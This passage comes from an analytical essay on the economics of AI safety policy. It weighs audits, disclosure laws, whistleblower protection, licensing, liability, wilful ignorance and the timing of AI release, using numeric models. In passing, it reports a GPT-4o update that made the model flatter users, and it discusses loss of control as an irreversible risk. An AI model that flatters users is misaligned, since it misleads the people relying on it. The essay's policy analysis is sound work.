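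The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments are voluntary, carry no penalties and do not require anyone to publish the results.

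In this form, the accord addresses ignorance. An auditor who discovered the danger would stop developer (b), but (a) and (c) could read the same report and release the system anyway. They could also look for a lenient auditor, since they choose whom to hire. For an audit to affect incentives, somebody other than the company would have to choose the auditor, and a bad result would have to hurt the company.

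The board committee could help when a company overrules its own testers, as OpenAI did when it released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The committee would have to hear from testers directly and be able to delay a launch. Meeting once a quarter to read a summary would achieve little.

Gan applied the racing model to the accord and found that the accord could reduce the danger without slowing any developer down. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if developers kept to their old pace, but in the model they raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because safety work has made speed less dangerous and finishing first is worth as much as before. With the same safety effort and a common rule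 on pace, the chance would be 4 percent.

The result is similar if the audits make safety research more productive instead. A 25 percent improvement would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 63 percent if developers kept to their original speed, but they accelerate, and the chance ends up at 66 percent. Turning the accord into law wouldn't change this, because each company could still choose its own speed.

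A voluntary agreement that cut the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points would still be a huge achievement. But that reduction depends on the companies multiplying their safety effort by five, which the accord does not require.

Gan's conclusion also assumes that developers already know the danger and race because they are competing for the lead, in which case an auditor could tell them nothing new about the danger. If they were racing out of ignorance instead, an audit that convinced them of the true odds would, by Gan's figures, slow them enough to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 12 percent. The accord is therefore either a modest safety measure or potentially a very powerful one, depending on what the companies currently believe and whether their auditors can find out the true odds.

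### Informing outsiders

Disclosure laws mostly give outsiders information that developers already have. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. Amodei says Anthropic supported it, along with similar laws in New York and Illinois, because the risks were still too unclear to write precise rules, and disclosure would provide the evidence for writing them later.

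A developer can't disclose a danger it doesn't know about, so developer (b) would honestly publish its figure of 0.5 percent. It might learn something if an outside researcher found a flaw in its tests, or if another company reported an accident with a similar system. Disclosure can also pressure developer (a), but only if the reaction from customers, insurers or lawmakers costs it more than the 7.5 it expects to gain. The penalties in SB 53 won't do that by themselves. They are capped at $1 million per violation, and they punish a company for failing to publish, failing to report or breaking its own published safety plan, rather than for releasing something dangerous.

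Who learns from these rules depends on their details. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary review in which the federal government can examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). Officials learn from this review, but other developers may not. In September, a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump to object that the process was confidential and to ask for the framework's publication (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials have a fair reason to keep some findings secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon would also help people make it, but this is a much weaker reason to keep the procedure secret.

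Disclosing capability findings immediately would address the race between developers. In Gan's model, if all developers did this, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. No current disclosure law is designed to bring about immediate publication of capability findings, and a law that made companies publish their safety tests would not change the race for the lead.

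Whistleblower protection helps when somebody inside a company knows more about a problem than the people who could act on it. An internal channel may be enough if the chief executive hasn't heard about the problem, but if the chief executive knows and doesn't care, the employee needs to be able to go to the government. SB 53 covers both routes for staff who work on the most serious risks, by banning retaliation and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

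Whistleblower protection reduces what an employee loses by speaking up. Suppose the person in AI Impacts' example, who deploys a model with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe to protect a career, values humanity's future eight times as much as that career. The expected loss from deploying the model is then 0.08 of a career. If speaking up would mean losing half a career, the person keeps quiet. If the law reduces that loss to a twentieth of a career, the person speaks up, provided that doing so would stop the model. If the chance of stopping it is less than about five in eight, silence is again the selfish choice. Whistleblower protection therefore needs a government that can act on the warning. It also doesn't help with a danger that nobody in the company has noticed.

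### Promises that depend on a test

Several developers have promised to take precautions, or to stop, if a test shows that a model has crossed some threshold. These conditional commitments are attractive when people disagree about the danger, because sceptics can agree to expensive measures that apply only if they turn out to be wrong.

But a voluntary commitment works only if the developer still wants to keep it after crossing the threshold. Developer (b) would stop after a bad result whether or not it had promised to. Developers (a) and (c) would still expect 7.5 from building and would be tempted to rewrite the policy. Companies do rewrite such policies. Anthropic, for example, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. A purely voluntary commitment is therefore mainly a remedy for ignorance. It makes a company decide in advance which results would matter. This is useful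 because a team that has spent a year on a model can easily persuade itself that a bad result isn't so bad.

A commitment can also help when two rival developers would each hold back if they trusted the other to do the same, as in the earlier case. But each would need a way to check that the other had run its tests honestly.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety plan, so these promises now have some legal force there. But the company writes the plan itself, so a selfish company has a good reason to make it vague. A company can also change its plan if it publishes the new version with a justification.

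Enforcing the promise while leaving the test optional could backfire. Developer (c) thinks there is a one in ten chance that its system is dangerous. If it must stop after a bad result, it expects 9 from taking the test and 9.75 from skipping it, so it would skip the test. An enforceable threshold therefore needs a compulsory test, which makes the commitment close to Amodei's licence.

### If regulators cannot foresee the harm

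The economist John Cochrane opposes requiring companies to get permission before they release a model. In *AI Must We Act Now*, a podcast from the libertarian think tank Cato, he argues that nobody knows what a completely new technology will do, so a government can't sensibly steer it. Early aeroplanes were dangerous too, he says, but people found and fixed the problems as they went along, without a regulator telling Orville Wright how to set the flaps. He also expects officials to use licences for censorship, starting by asking each model who won the 2020 election, and expects established companies to welcome a rule that keeps out competitors.

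Cochrane asked "where's the market failure?" when criticising a statement by economists that concentrated on job losses, and the question is reasonable for job losses. For catastrophes, the market failure is clear, because developers don't bear most of the harm, can't pay for it afterwards and may lose a valuable lead if they slow down alone.

The argument about foresight is better, and Amodei accepts part of it. He writes that a law passed in 2023 or 2024 might well have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real risks, but he replies that some of the risks are now concrete enough to test for. That justifies licensing only for those risks. This limit also partly answers the worry about censorship, because an examiner checking whether a model can design a pathogen has no legitimate reason to ask it about elections. But the list of risks could grow, and Amodei himself wants safeguards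 against political favouritism.

He also compares AI to aviation, but draws the opposite conclusion to Cochrane's. Both have a point. The US government didn't start certifying aircraft until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, 23 years after the Wrights' first flight, and the crashes in between taught people a lot about what to certify. Learning from crashes was tolerable because each one killed few people, but it would be a terrible way to learn about a system that could kill millions.

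How accurate a licensor must be depends on how common dangerous systems are. Suppose one in ten systems is dangerous and does society 30 units of harm, the rest are harmless and bring 20 units of benefit each, and developers would build all of them if no licence were required. Licensing then does more good than harm only if the licensor refuses dangerous systems at more than six times the rate at which it refuses harmless ones. A licensor that caught every dangerous system but also refused a fifth of the harmless ones would leave society worse off than having no licence. If half of all systems were dangerous, a licensor that decided by coin toss would do more good than harm.

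So Cochrane's conclusion depends on most systems being harmless, as well as on regulators being ignorant. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he attacks a passage by the economist Daron Acemoglu that starts from a similar premise about ignorance. Acemoglu writes that disrupting complex societies can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences and concludes that we should urgently pay attention to them, while Cochrane concludes that we should relax. We can't tell which of them is right from the premise they share.

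The worry that a licence would protect incumbents is also fair, especially when the person proposing it, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. A fixed testing cost of 11 would drive out a small company whose harmless system is worth 10 to it, while a company that expected to earn 1,000 could easily pay. Amodei's threshold would exempt companies that use little computing power, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with Anthropic.

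Finally, even a good test goes out of date, and laws are slow to change. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes this "pacing problem" as one of the main reasons developers underinvest in safety. Lawmakers can reduce it by specifying the risks in the law and letting the testers update the tests, although this gives more discretion to the officials whom Cochrane distrusts.

### The proposals sorted

The last column describes how a remedy for incentives would work on a developer that means well but is mistaken, and how a remedy for ignorance would work on one that knows the danger and doesn't care. For proposals that can address both problems, the column gives the case they handle worst.

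| Proposal | Problem it fixes | Condition for success | Result if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective tax | Incentives | The government can estimate the expected harm | A well-meaning developer pays and builds |
| Tax on computing power | Incentives, roughly | Danger rises with computing power | The developer pays, and may cut safety research |
| Subsidy for safeguards | Incentives | Officials can recognise real safeguards | A well-meaning developer takes money it may not have needed and still misjudges the danger |
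| Liability | Incentives | Victims can sue and the company can pay | The developer underestimates its bill and builds |
| Extra damages for near misses | Incentives, and some ignorance | Near misses are common and the company can pay | The developer builds, but the first near miss may correct it |
| Compulsory insurance | Incentives, and ignorance if the insurer knows more | The policy covers most of the harm | An insurer with the same mistaken beliefs charges too little |
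| Windfall clause | Incentives (the contest for the lead) | Companies value the donations and keep their word | The developer sees little danger in racing and doesn't sign |
| Common rule on pace | Incentives | It binds everyone and inspectors can detect cheating | It still restrains the developer, but officials may choose the wrong pace |
| Evaluations and interpretability | Ignorance of the danger | The result is accurate and could change a decision | The developer learns nothing that stops it |
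| Forecasting | Ignorance of the danger | Forecasts are accurate enough to act on | The developer uses them to plan a faster race |
| Incident reporting | Ignorance, mainly other developers' | Small harms come before large ones | Other developers read the report and carry on |
| Alignment research | Ignorance of the remedy | The remedy works | The developer uses it only if it is cheap |
| Compulsory test without a veto | Ignorance of the danger | Officials require the right test | The developer fails the test and builds |
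| Licence with a veto | Both | Officials require the right test and rarely refuse harmless systems | If officials are ignorant too, dangerous systems pass or harmless ones fail |
| Required safeguard | Both | Officials know a safeguard that works | If nobody knows one, the developer pays for a useless precaution |
| External audit | Ignorance, and incentives if a bad result is costly | The auditor is competent and independent | The developer hires a lenient auditor or ignores the report |
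| Disclosure law | Outsiders' ignorance, and incentives if outsiders can punish | The developer knows the danger | A mistaken developer honestly reports that its system is safe |
| Whistleblower protection | Both, when an employee knows the danger | Somebody can act on the warning | If nobody in the company knows, there is no warning |
| Conditional commitment | Ignorance, and incentives if enforced | The test is compulsory and the threshold is clear | The developer skips the test or rewrites the promise |

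## Can bad incentives cause the ignorance?

Developers (b) and (c) in the running example put the chance of disaster at 0.5 percent when it is 5 percent. They may just have made a mistake. But a developer also decides which tests to run, whom to hire and which warnings to discuss, and it has a financial stake in all of these decisions. If its incentives keep it ignorant, the two diagnoses overlap.

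### Knowledge that rivals get for free

Learning how to make a system safe can be expensive, but copying the answer costs almost nothing. Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and its producer can't easily stop others from using it. Safety knowledge is often close to a public good. The company that produces it pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so companies tend to produce too little.

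Suppose three selfish, informed developers like (a) are each building a system, and research could discover a safeguard that costs 1 to install. Each developer would save 2.25 in expected losses, for a net gain of 1.25. If the research costs 2, no developer will pay for it alone, even though their combined gain would be 3.75. Society would gain far more, because each safeguard prevents 45 of expected harm.

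This calculation leaves out the harm that a catastrophe at one company, unlike an ordinary product fault, does to its rivals. If a disaster at any of the companies costs every developer 50, a developer that gives its safeguard away also protects itself from its rivals' systems. It gains another 2.25 for each of the two rivals that install the safeguard, which brings its total gain to 5.75, and it would now pay for the research by itself. Shared danger therefore makes safety research less vulnerable to free riding than most kinds of invention. The problem returns if the research costs more than 5.75, even though the three developers together would gain 17.25. Even a developer willing to pay would rather wait for a rival to do it.

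Selling the knowledge is difficult because buyers can't judge a finding's worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to buy it. A patent helps with some safeguards, but the other developers would do without them if the fee were above 1.25. A government that paid for the research and published it would avoid both problems. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) examine the question internationally in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, drawing lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

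Courts can also make the problem worse by relying only on an industry's customs to decide what counts as reasonable care. According to *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), an industry can fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution even if all its companies and customers are rational, because no single company has enough reason to find out whether the precaution is worthwhile. The article concludes that judges should look beyond custom. If every AI developer omits a safeguard, the reason may only be that nobody has investigated it.

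### Not wanting to know

People sometimes avoid facts that would oblige them to act. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this with a game in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006), and Spiekermann describes the game in detail in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013). One player chose how both would be paid, and neither learned who the other was. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the other player $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When choosers could see these amounts, 74 percent picked B.

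In another version, choosers still knew that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but there was an even chance that the other player's payments were swapped, so that A was better for both. Choosers could click a button to find out for free. Forty-four percent did not click, and 86 percent of those chose A. Among people who clicked and found that A would leave the other player with $1, only 25 percent chose A.

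Not everyone who declined to click was avoiding an awkward fact. In the first version, 26 percent took the $6 knowing the consequences, and such people have no reason to click. If they were equally common in the second version, they made up at most 26 percentage points of the 44 percent who didn't click. The remaining 18 points or more were people who would have been fair if they had seen the amounts.

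*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the finding in a double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in games of this kind. Forty percent of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when the experimenters provided it.

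Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. The meta-analysis also found evidence that people were looking for an excuse. Spiekermann mentions the more charitable possibility that some people sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they are unsure of the consequences.

Either kind of person could run an AI company. A developer might have the same stakes and beliefs as (c) but feel obliged to stop if a test showed its system to be dangerous. As with the enforced promise to stop in the previous section, it would expect 9.75 without the test and 9 with it, so it would skip even a free test. Skipping the test leaves the developer 0.75 better off and society 3 worse off, because the expected total for society, which includes everyone's gains as well as the harm, is 18 with the test and 15 without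 it.

A fine of only 1 for skipping the test would be enough for this conscientious developer, because it would stop on its own after a bad result, whereas (c) would build anyway.

The experiments involve strangers, a few dollars and a single click, so they can't show how often companies behave this way. AI companies employ people whose job is to look for problems, and some publish embarrassing results. If wilful ignorance exists at these companies, they probably neglect to design tests more often than they refuse to run obvious ones.

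### When the law makes it costly to know

Making companies pay for harm usually gives them a reason to investigate it. In the running example, full liability made a perfect test worth 4 to (c), which otherwise had no use for one. Steven Shavell studied this effect in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises his results as showing that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about a risk as society would want. Under negligence, the outcome varies with the details of the rule, including whether liability depends on a company's decision to inform itself as well as on the care it took.

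Those details matter in the running example. Suppose courts excuse a developer that had no reason to suspect the danger but make it pay for all the harm if it had seen a bad test result.

| Rule | (c) skips the test | (c) takes the test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it knew of the danger | 9.75 | 9 | Skips |
| Liable if it knew or failed to test | 5 | 9 | Tests |
| Strictly liable | 5 | 9 | Tests |

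A rule that excuses ignorance discourages (c) from looking for risks, just as a conscience discourages the developer that would rather not look. Courts can correct this by treating the failure to test as careless in itself, but they can also overcorrect. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report an argument by Kaplow and Shavell that negligence rules can make companies investigate too much, because a company that meets the standard of care escapes liability.

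Strict liability stops encouraging tests when a company can't pay the full damages. If (c) could pay at most 100 in damages, it would still expect to gain 2.5 from a system it knew was dangerous. It would build the system whatever the test result, so the test would be worthless to it.

Insurance can also make ignorance attractive. A company that tests its product learns whether its accidents would be cheap or expensive, and its premium changes accordingly. A cautious company can avoid that gamble by not testing and buying a policy at the average price. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this advantage can outweigh the benefit of knowing which precautions to take. If insurers test the systems themselves, as Trout and colleagues propose for AI agents, the developer can no longer choose to stay ignorant.

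Disclosure laws have a similar weakness. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled companies that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers are somewhat suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a company that is hiding something from one that never tested. Compulsory disclosure stops companies from hiding bad results, which makes testing less valuable to them.

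Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky. Its maker earns 12 if buyers know it is safe and 4 if they know it is risky. Under compulsory disclosure, buyers know that a silent company hasn't tested, and it earns 7. A company that tests earns 8 on average, so the test is worth 1. Under voluntary disclosure, a silent company earns only 6, because it might be hiding a bad result. A company that tests earns 12 if it reports a good result and 6 if it hides a bad one, an average of 9, so the test is worth 3. If the test costs 2, companies will run it only under voluntary disclosure.

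Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether buyers gain more from hearing more good news or from hearing the bad news that companies would have hidden. The same is true under negligence. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, because buyers know they will be compensated and don't need to worry about the risk.

Their model fits a faulty AI product better than an AI catastrophe. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so a frightening test result might barely reduce sales. A developer may worry more about how regulators and lawmakers will react. Even so, a duty to report incidents, like the one in California's SB 53, gives developers a slight reason not to look hard for them. Lawmakers can remove that reason by requiring the tests as well as the reports.

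### Convenient beliefs

An incentive can also change what people believe about facts they have already seen. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow in which pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes but were paid at different, arbitrary rates. The better-paid person divided the pair's earnings and kept 59 percent on average. When the same people then divided money between two strangers who had been paid at those rates, they still tended to favour the better-paid stranger, although they had nothing to gain. People who had never divided their own earnings split the strangers' money equally.

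The chance to keep more money seems to have changed what some participants thought was fair, and the new belief lasted after the incentive had gone. (A sceptic could reply that they simply identified with the better-paid stranger.)

In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2012) models how such beliefs might spread through an organisation whose members receive good or bad news about a joint project. Someone who accepts bad news can stop in time but has to live with the dread, while someone who explains it away stays hopeful and carries on. If colleagues carry on with a harmful project, everyone's prospects get worse, which makes the truth more painful to accept and denial more tempting, an effect Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

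Let *r* be the chance of good news, *H* and *L* the project's value after good and bad news, and *s* the share of each person's result that depends on colleagues. If *L* is negative and

(1 - *r*) × (*H* - *L*) < *s* × (-*L*),

then, for people with a certain taste for hope, the group can settle into either realism or denial. Both sustain themselves, because each person does best by thinking as the others do.

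For example, suppose the project is worth 10 after good news and -10 after bad news, and good news has a 90 percent chance. The condition holds once colleagues determine more than a fifth of each person's result. If good and bad news were equally likely, the condition would never hold. Bénabou therefore expects collective denial to be most likely in groups that work on new, complex technologies with a small chance of disaster, especially if their members can't easily leave.

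He also finds that making the bad news worse can push a realistic group into denial when its members' fates are closely tied. An activist who exaggerates the danger to shock an AI company could therefore make its staff less willing to listen.

Bénabou's best evidence comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who followed other industries. Employees of the bank Bear Stearns held 30 percent of its stock until the last day. People who knowingly gamble with other people's money don't usually risk so much of their own. Bénabou acknowledges that no one had formally studied such beliefs at the level of a whole company, so he relies on case studies and official inquiries for that part of the argument.

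Frontier developers fit his description of the groups at risk in several ways, but some of their leaders talk openly about human extinction, which would be strange if they were in denial. Perhaps they state odds they don't really believe. A company can also end up with convenient beliefs without anyone deceiving themselves. People who think the work is too dangerous turn down the job or resign, so those who remain are less worried.

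If denial is the problem, another test report may not help, because people can explain that away too. Bénabou argues that organisations should commit in advance to protecting dissenters, since everyone may want to silence them once the bad news arrives. In his model, subordinates take their beliefs from their leaders because leaders' mistakes affect subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes affect leaders. An auditor who convinces the chief executive may therefore change the whole company's beliefs.

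### When the most optimistic developer acts

Ignorance can also be mistaken for greed. If nine developers judge a system too dangerous to release and a tenth releases it, the tenth may only have misjudged the danger, though an observer might assume that it cares less about other people.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which everyone wants what is best for society and anyone can act alone. Each member estimates the value of an action with some random error, and the action happens if the most optimistic member thinks it is worthwhile. A harmful action can therefore go ahead even if nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859 a wealthy Australian grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits, believing they "could do little harm". Many others could have introduced rabbits, but it took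 only one person to do it, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful system safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one developer releases the system is therefore

1 - 0.9^10 = 0.65.

| Each developer's chance of error | 1 developer | 3 developers | 10 developers |
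|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 27 percent | 65 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 14 percent | 40 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 3 percent | 10 percent |

Better tests reduce each developer's chance of error, but ten developers that each err 1 percent of the time are together still about as dangerous as one that errs 10 percent of the time. A joint decision can help much more. If ten developers each err 10 percent of the time, independently, requiring two of them to approve a release lowers the chance of a harmful release from 65 to 26 percent. Requiring six lowers it to about 1 in 7,000.

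Fining a developer for the harm it causes does little here, because the developer that releases the system is the one that expects no harm, and therefore no fine, and it already cares about the victims. A large enough charge on every release would stop that developer, but it would also stop the release of safe systems.

Developers can reduce the problem without a formal vote if each treats its rivals' restraint as evidence that a system is harmful. Suppose half of all systems are harmful, and each developer misjudges 10 percent of harmful systems and 10 percent of safe ones. A developer that thinks a system is safe, but learns that two others independently judged it harmful, should conclude that the odds are 9 to 1 that it is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues show that even when members of a group can't communicate, each should demand stronger evidence before acting, and that the larger the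 group, the stronger the evidence should be.

All these figures depend on the developers making independent mistakes. But real developers read the same papers, use similar tests and hire one another's staff. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, ten developers would be no more likely than one to release a harmful system, and a vote would achieve nothing. An outside examiner with different methods might then be more useful than another developer's opinion.

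Joint decisions can also block good systems. If all ten developers had to agree, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system, they would block 65 percent of the safe ones. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this reverse of the curse and give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that they also concede history does not clearly support their advice to conform. That is a good reason not to require agreement for every new product, but a weaker one when an irreversible mistake could kill millions of people.

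Ethan Bueno de Mesquita notes in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies racing for profit may want common rules too. People who disagree about whether the problem is bad incentives or ignorance can therefore agree on a binding joint decision.

### What is left of the distinction?

Bad incentives and ignorance aren't really competing explanations of recklessness, since bad incentives can cause ignorance. But the remedy for ignorance need not match its cause. The conscientious developer stays ignorant because of an incentive: it avoids a test because a bad result would cost it money. A flat tax of 5 on building wouldn't change that. The developer would expect 4.75 without the test and 4.5 with it, so it would still skip the test and build. An official could end its ignorance by running the test and handing over the result.

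Changing the incentives can also come too late to change what a developer believes. Konow's participants kept favouring the better-paid stranger when they no longer had money at stake, and a developer that has convinced itself its system is safe may still believe so after the law changes. We can therefore still sort proposals by what a developer believes and wants when it decides, regardless of how it formed those beliefs.

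The cause of the ignorance matters more when the developer has to decide again whether to look. A test ordered by an official stops one dangerous system, but the developer still has 0.75 to gain by not looking at the next one, and the official may not know which test to order. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American mattress makers had to test their products against a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to test them for longer or check whether the smoke was toxic. A company that paid for all the harm from its mattresses would have had a reason to test the smoke without anyone telling it to.

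## If nobody knows how harmful AI is, should it be released sooner or later?

No test can show what AI will do to schools, elections or jobs over ten years in the way that burning a mattress shows whether its smoke is toxic. Even a developer that cares about everyone therefore has to choose between holding its system back while researchers study it and releasing it to see what happens. Economists call the first option learning by waiting, because people find out about harms as time passes, and the second learning by doing, because people find out by building or using the technology. Someone who blames AI risk entirely on ignorance could favour either, so we can't decide how fast to go from that diagnosis alone.

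### One choice in four situations

Suppose a system gives society a benefit of 20 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it also does 50 in damage per period, for a net loss of 30 per period. The chance that it is harmful is 30 percent, so a period of use is worth 0.7 × 20 - 0.3 × 30 = 5 on average. A public-spirited developer can release the system now or wait one period, but nobody can withdraw it after release.

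Releasing now is worth 5 in each period, or 10 in total. Suppose researchers who study the system for one period have an 80 percent chance of discovering any harm. A developer that waits gives up the first period's gains but then releases a harmful system only if the researchers missed the harm. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 20 - 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 = 12.2, so the developer should wait.

If the harm shows up only when people use the system, the 80 percent becomes zero. Waiting is then worth just 5, because the developer would release the system a period later knowing no more than before, so it should release at once. The release will reveal any harm, but too late for anyone to do anything about it.

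The table adds the same two cases for a system that the developer can withdraw after one period.

| Can the developer withdraw the system? | What reveals the harm? | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Time, in 80 percent of cases | 10 | 12.2 |
| No | Only release | 10 | 5 |
| Yes | Time, in 80 percent of cases | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| Yes | Only release | 19 | 5 |

The developer is equally public-spirited in all four rows, but waiting is better only in the first, and even there only if researchers would find the harm more than 56 percent of the time. In the third row, researchers make their discovery whether or not anyone is using the system, so the developer might as well release it, collect the first period's gains, and withdraw it if they find harm.

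### When time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the case in the first row across a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster is coming, it strikes at a random date, so each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. When it strikes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

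A sector should adopt the new technology once

gain per year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would strike if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. *K* is the total the sector would lose from then on if it were stuck with a harmful technology. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and more sectors meet the condition, starting with those where the technology could do the least harm.

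In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. Under these assumptions, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere. By then, the probability that a disaster is still to come has fallen to about 3 percent.

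In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement can justify slower adoption because they assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters, while a disaster would spoil all of it.

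The figure of 40 years depends heavily on how productive the new technology is assumed to be at the start. In the model, both technologies are equally productive at first, so early adopters have almost nothing to gain. Under the model's formula, the first sector should switch after about 18 years and the last after 43. If the new technology started out 20 percent more productive, the first sector should switch after only three years, but the last should still wait about 35. The case for caution in the most dangerous sectors therefore depends much less on this assumption than the case for holding AI back everywhere does.

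Firms in the model adopt the technology too fast because they don't bear all the damage. In one version, a firm whose use of the technology would do damage worth four times its output counts only half of that damage. The last firms then switch after about 31 years, 12 years too early. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy, so it would adopt early when society would want it to wait. A single tax rate for every sector can't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

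In this model, a planner who cares about everyone takes four decades to adopt AI, because waiting reveals more about how harmful AI is and adoption is hard to reverse. Selfishness makes adoption faster.

### When only use reveals the harm

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes the opposite view. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risks are real and that the only appropriate way to address them is to "ship product and learn". Altman has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but a planner without one could reach it too.

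*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the argument formally. It keeps the benevolent planner but changes how the planner learns. A planner who waits without adopting AI learns nothing, because if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from release can make adoption worthwhile even for a pessimist. Suppose the chance of harm in the two-period example is 50 percent instead of 30. The first period loses 5 on average. But a full release reveals whether the system is harmful, and the developer continues only if it isn't, so the second period is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10. Releasing now therefore gains 5 overall, while never releasing gains nothing. The developer should release at any probability of harm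 up to 57 percent, compared with 40 percent if it learned nothing from release.

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from early users can make a partial release the best choice in Gans's model, even if a developer that could learn nothing would release to everyone or to no one. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the developer should release the system to 78 percent of users at first, which is worth 10.4, compared with 10 for releasing it to everyone. If the harm appears, the other 22 percent escape it. At a 42 percent chance of harm, a developer that could learn nothing would stay out of the market, but one that learns by doing should release to 46 percent of users.

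The two models therefore rest on different assumptions about whether people can discover the harms of AI without using it widely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can, mainly for simplicity, though they think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also list learning from early adoption as a subject for future work. Gans doubts that anyone can assess the effects on jobs, misinformation or education in a laboratory. For example, an early trial in schools might show that AI makes students less motivated but miss the benefits of personalised teaching that take longer to appear.

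Whether AI should be released sooner or later depends on the harm. The biology trial showed that researchers can study how much AI helps people with weapons without giving the public an unfiltered model, whereas OpenAI found out how badly its flattering update to GPT-4o behaved only by releasing it. Releasing all AI at the same speed would be wrong for at least one of these harms.

Loss of control might be the worst case if it appears only at large scale and nobody can reverse it. It would then belong in the second row of the table, where the developer has to rely on its initial estimate of the danger. If the damage is 50, an all-or-nothing release is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below 40 percent. If the damage is 1,000, the threshold is 2 percent, the same as in the original example, and learning by doing does not raise it.

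#### What would a pause teach?

In 2023 an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, replies that a pause is justified only if people learn something during it. This holds even in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which favours delay. With their numbers, six months without a disaster would lower the probability of one from 20 percent to 19.6 percent, so waiting alone would have achieved very little. The letter's signatories wanted researchers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which could have taught them more.

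In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans instead proposes running more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. This is attractive, but it doesn't follow from his formal model, in which a release to 5 percent of users finds the harm only 5 percent of the time. Small experiments help only if the harms show up quickly in small groups.

In the irreversible example, a release to 5 percent of users would be worth 13.8 if it always revealed the harm, more than either waiting or releasing to everyone. It would beat an immediate full release only if it revealed the harm more than 56 percent of the time. That seems plausible for a model that gives dangerous medical advice, but much less plausible for one that changes how a whole country votes.

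### Selfish and over-optimistic developers

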